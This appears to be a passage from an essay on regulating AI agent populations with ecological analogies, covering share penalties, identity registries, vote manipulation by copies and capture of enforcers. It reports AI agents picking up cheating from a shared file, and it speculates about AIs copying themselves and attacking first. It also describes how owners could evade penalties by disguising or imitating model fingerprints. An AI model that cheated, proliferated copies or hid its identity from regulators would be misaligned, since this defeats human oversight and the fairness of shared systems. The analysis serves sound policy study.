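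In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and every payment uses up some of the trust along the path from payer to recipient. An attacker can create any number of fake agents that vouch for one another, but honest agents can't lose more than the trust they extended to the attacker's group. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest agents' exposure stayed within bounds.

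These defences stop one owner from posing as many. They don't reveal when many separate owners use the same strategy, so a regulator would still need the behavioural tests.

### Penalties that owners can see coming

Bacteria become resistant through random mutations, most of which don't help, whereas an agent's owner can read the rules of a penalty and look for a way around it before incurring it. For example, the owner can change the agent's surface behaviour, such as its wording or timing, without changing its decisions.

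Simple disguises have worked poorly so far. Random pauses made Lugoloobi and colleagues' method much less accurate, but retraining it on recordings with pauses restored most of the lost accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents told to hide their identity still wrote in ways that helped reveal the model. Deliberate imitation is a greater threat. GhostPrint, which Wang and colleagues cite, showed that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. A company could also increase a rival's penalty by running agents that imitate the rival's strategy.

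But foresight can also make a check more effective. A virus limits a strain only by killing bacteria, whereas a company may change its plans as soon as it hears about a penalty. Some operators may have stopped using Geth to avoid such a penalty.

Disguise also matters less if a regulator groups agents by shared weaknesses. If an owner changes an agent enough that an exploit no longer works on it, the owner has added the kind of variety the penalty is meant to encourage.

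### Agents that decide how many copies to run

Ordinary game theory fixes the set of players, while the replicator equation lets the number of agents using a strategy change without anyone planning it. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) combines the two by studying players that choose how many copies of themselves to run. Vallier treats each player as a lasting "lineage" with its own goals and a budget of resources such as computing power, and treats its copies as temporary workers. The lineage starts copies and shuts them down as needed, and competition gives more resources to lineages that earn more from them.

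Vallier argues that copying defeats fair voting. If 60 agents prefer one option and 40 prefer another, a lineage in the minority can win by adding 21 copies. According to Vallier's theorem, a voting rule can't prevent this if it treats all voters and options equally, responds to added support and lets any option win. The result is unsurprising for rules that give every agent an equal vote. Vallier suggests restricting who can create voters, weighting votes by computing cost, or replacing votes with other mechanisms such as prediction markets.

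Under a density-dependent check, extra copies are a disadvantage as long as the regulator recognizes them, because each one increases the penalty on all the others. Suppose c is 0.2 and the computing power for each A-agent could earn 1.00 in some other use. Independent owners would keep adding A-agents until 1.10 − 0.2x fell to 1.00, which happens at a share of 50%. A single lineage would count the harm that each new copy does to the rest. Its profit is proportional to

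x(0.10 − 0.2x)

which is highest at a share of 25%. A lineage that plans ahead may therefore be easier to restrain than many separate users. This advantage disappears if it can pass off its copies as unrelated agents.

Speed is a more serious problem. In Vaid's experiments, agents picked up cheating from a shared file within a single round. If the ratio of A-users to everyone else doubled each day, A would go from 1% to 56% of the population in a week, long before a regulator relying on quarterly figures could respond. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent can act and how many resources it can use, like the automatic trading halts in financial markets, but acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to determine. But owners can also replace software quickly, so a timely penalty could reverse a takeover much faster than returning sea stars can push back mussels.

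### Where new strategies come from

Mutation and migration keep supplying bacterial communities with new strains, but new leading AI models come from only a few developers. If those developers build similar models, a penalty can only move users from one similar model to another.

A penalty does reward developers for offering an alternative, but the alternative can replace an existing strategy instead of adding to the number in use. With c = 0.2, A and B both earn 0.95 at the balance point. A new strategy, C, that is as good as A would earn almost 1.10 while it was rare, so it would spread. A and C would each end up with half the population and earn 1.00. B could earn no more than that, so it would die out, and the population would still have only two strategies.

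B survives alongside both only if c is above 0.2, the same threshold as when one company runs A under two names. A regulator who looks only at shares therefore can't tell a real competitor from a second name for the same company.

AI has an advantage over nature because developers can store a model and restore it later, which no one can do with an extinct species. Anyone can also modify a model whose weights are public. But modified versions may share the original's defects, even if Yan and colleagues' questions identify them as different models.

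### Would many AIs coexist as plankton do?

Hutchinson's question of why so many plankton species coexist also comes up in online debates about powerful future AIs. People who expect many AIs to coexist in the same way note that AI systems increasingly consist of specialized parts. They also argue that a leader may never get far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals, because self-improvement may bring diminishing returns and training a new model takes months.

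Sceptics reply that we mostly see the ecosystems that happened to last. Lake Victoria lost hundreds of cichlid fish species, and Guam lost most of its forest birds. Sceptics also point out that people cooperate because nobody can manage alone. An AI that could run unlimited copies of itself might not need anyone else and might gain by attacking first.

Plankton are weak evidence that AIs would coexist, because viruses may help keep plankton communities varied, and AIs may have no equivalent. A check could also reduce variety among AIs if it suppresses rare strategies along with common ones. Introduced predators, the Nile perch in Lake Victoria and the brown tree snake on Guam, did much of the damage to native species there, and they ate rare species as well as common ones.

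Coexistence wouldn't guarantee safety. If AIs that spend resources on helping people grow more slowly than those that don't, competition could eliminate the helpful ones and still leave many other kinds. But a population of mostly well-behaved AIs might be able to restrain a dangerous one if attack isn't much easier than defence.

### Who runs the check?

Viruses and sea stars limit their prey by feeding on it, so they need no funding or instructions. Someone has to pay for an artificial check, decide when to apply it and correct its mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that in open online environments, nobody may have the authority to issue identities or set rules for every agent.

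They also describe how successful agents could gain influence over the registries and reputation systems that other agents depend on, and use it to strengthen their lead. They suggest remedies including taxes, ceilings and redistribution, which they expect to work best for things the system already tracks, such as reputation scores. But agents would also have reason to influence whoever sets those taxes and ceilings.

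Several enforcers would be harder to capture than one. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would have competing registrars issue identities so that no single organisation controls them. But owners might choose the most lenient registrar. Douceur's result also favours a central authority, which is the best arrangement for preventing fake identities but the most exposed to capture.

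A check could instead rely on self-interest, as in nature. Criminals already have a reason to attack the most common model, because an exploit for it works on more victims. A regulator could pay researchers who find flaws before criminals do, with a bounty proportional to the number of agents affected, and bill the developers for it. At $1 per agent, a flaw would earn $1 million in a model with a million agents and $10,000 in a model with 10,000. Researchers would then concentrate on the most common model without being told to. However, like AlphaStar's exploiters, they might make that model more robust without making it less common.

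### When the common strategy is the better one

A share penalty can hold back a strategy that spread because it is safe or honest, such as refusing to help burglars, and protect a harmful one that is rare. A penalty on giving similar answers would also discourage accuracy, because most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. If 90 of 100 agents answer correctly and the other ten each make a different mistake, those ten would receive the smallest penalties. A regulator could avoid this by measuring similarity only among wrong answers, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did.

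The natural remedy is to add a separate penalty for known harm. Suppose each B-agent does 0.30 of damage to other people, and this amount is subtracted from its payoff. B's payoff falls from 1.00 to 0.70, the gap widens to 0.40, and a share penalty of 0.2 no longer keeps B in the population. If A does the damage instead, its payoff falls to 0.80, and B takes over. The share penalty then protects only strategies whose payoffs are close to the leader's after harm is subtracted.

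A share penalty adds little protection against harms that a regulator can already charge for. The reason to have one is to guard against flaws that nobody has found yet and disasters that happen only when many agents fail at once. These dangers grow with a strategy's share, but how much they matter depends on what the agents do, so a regulator might set c near zero for agents that recommend films and much higher for agents that approve payments.
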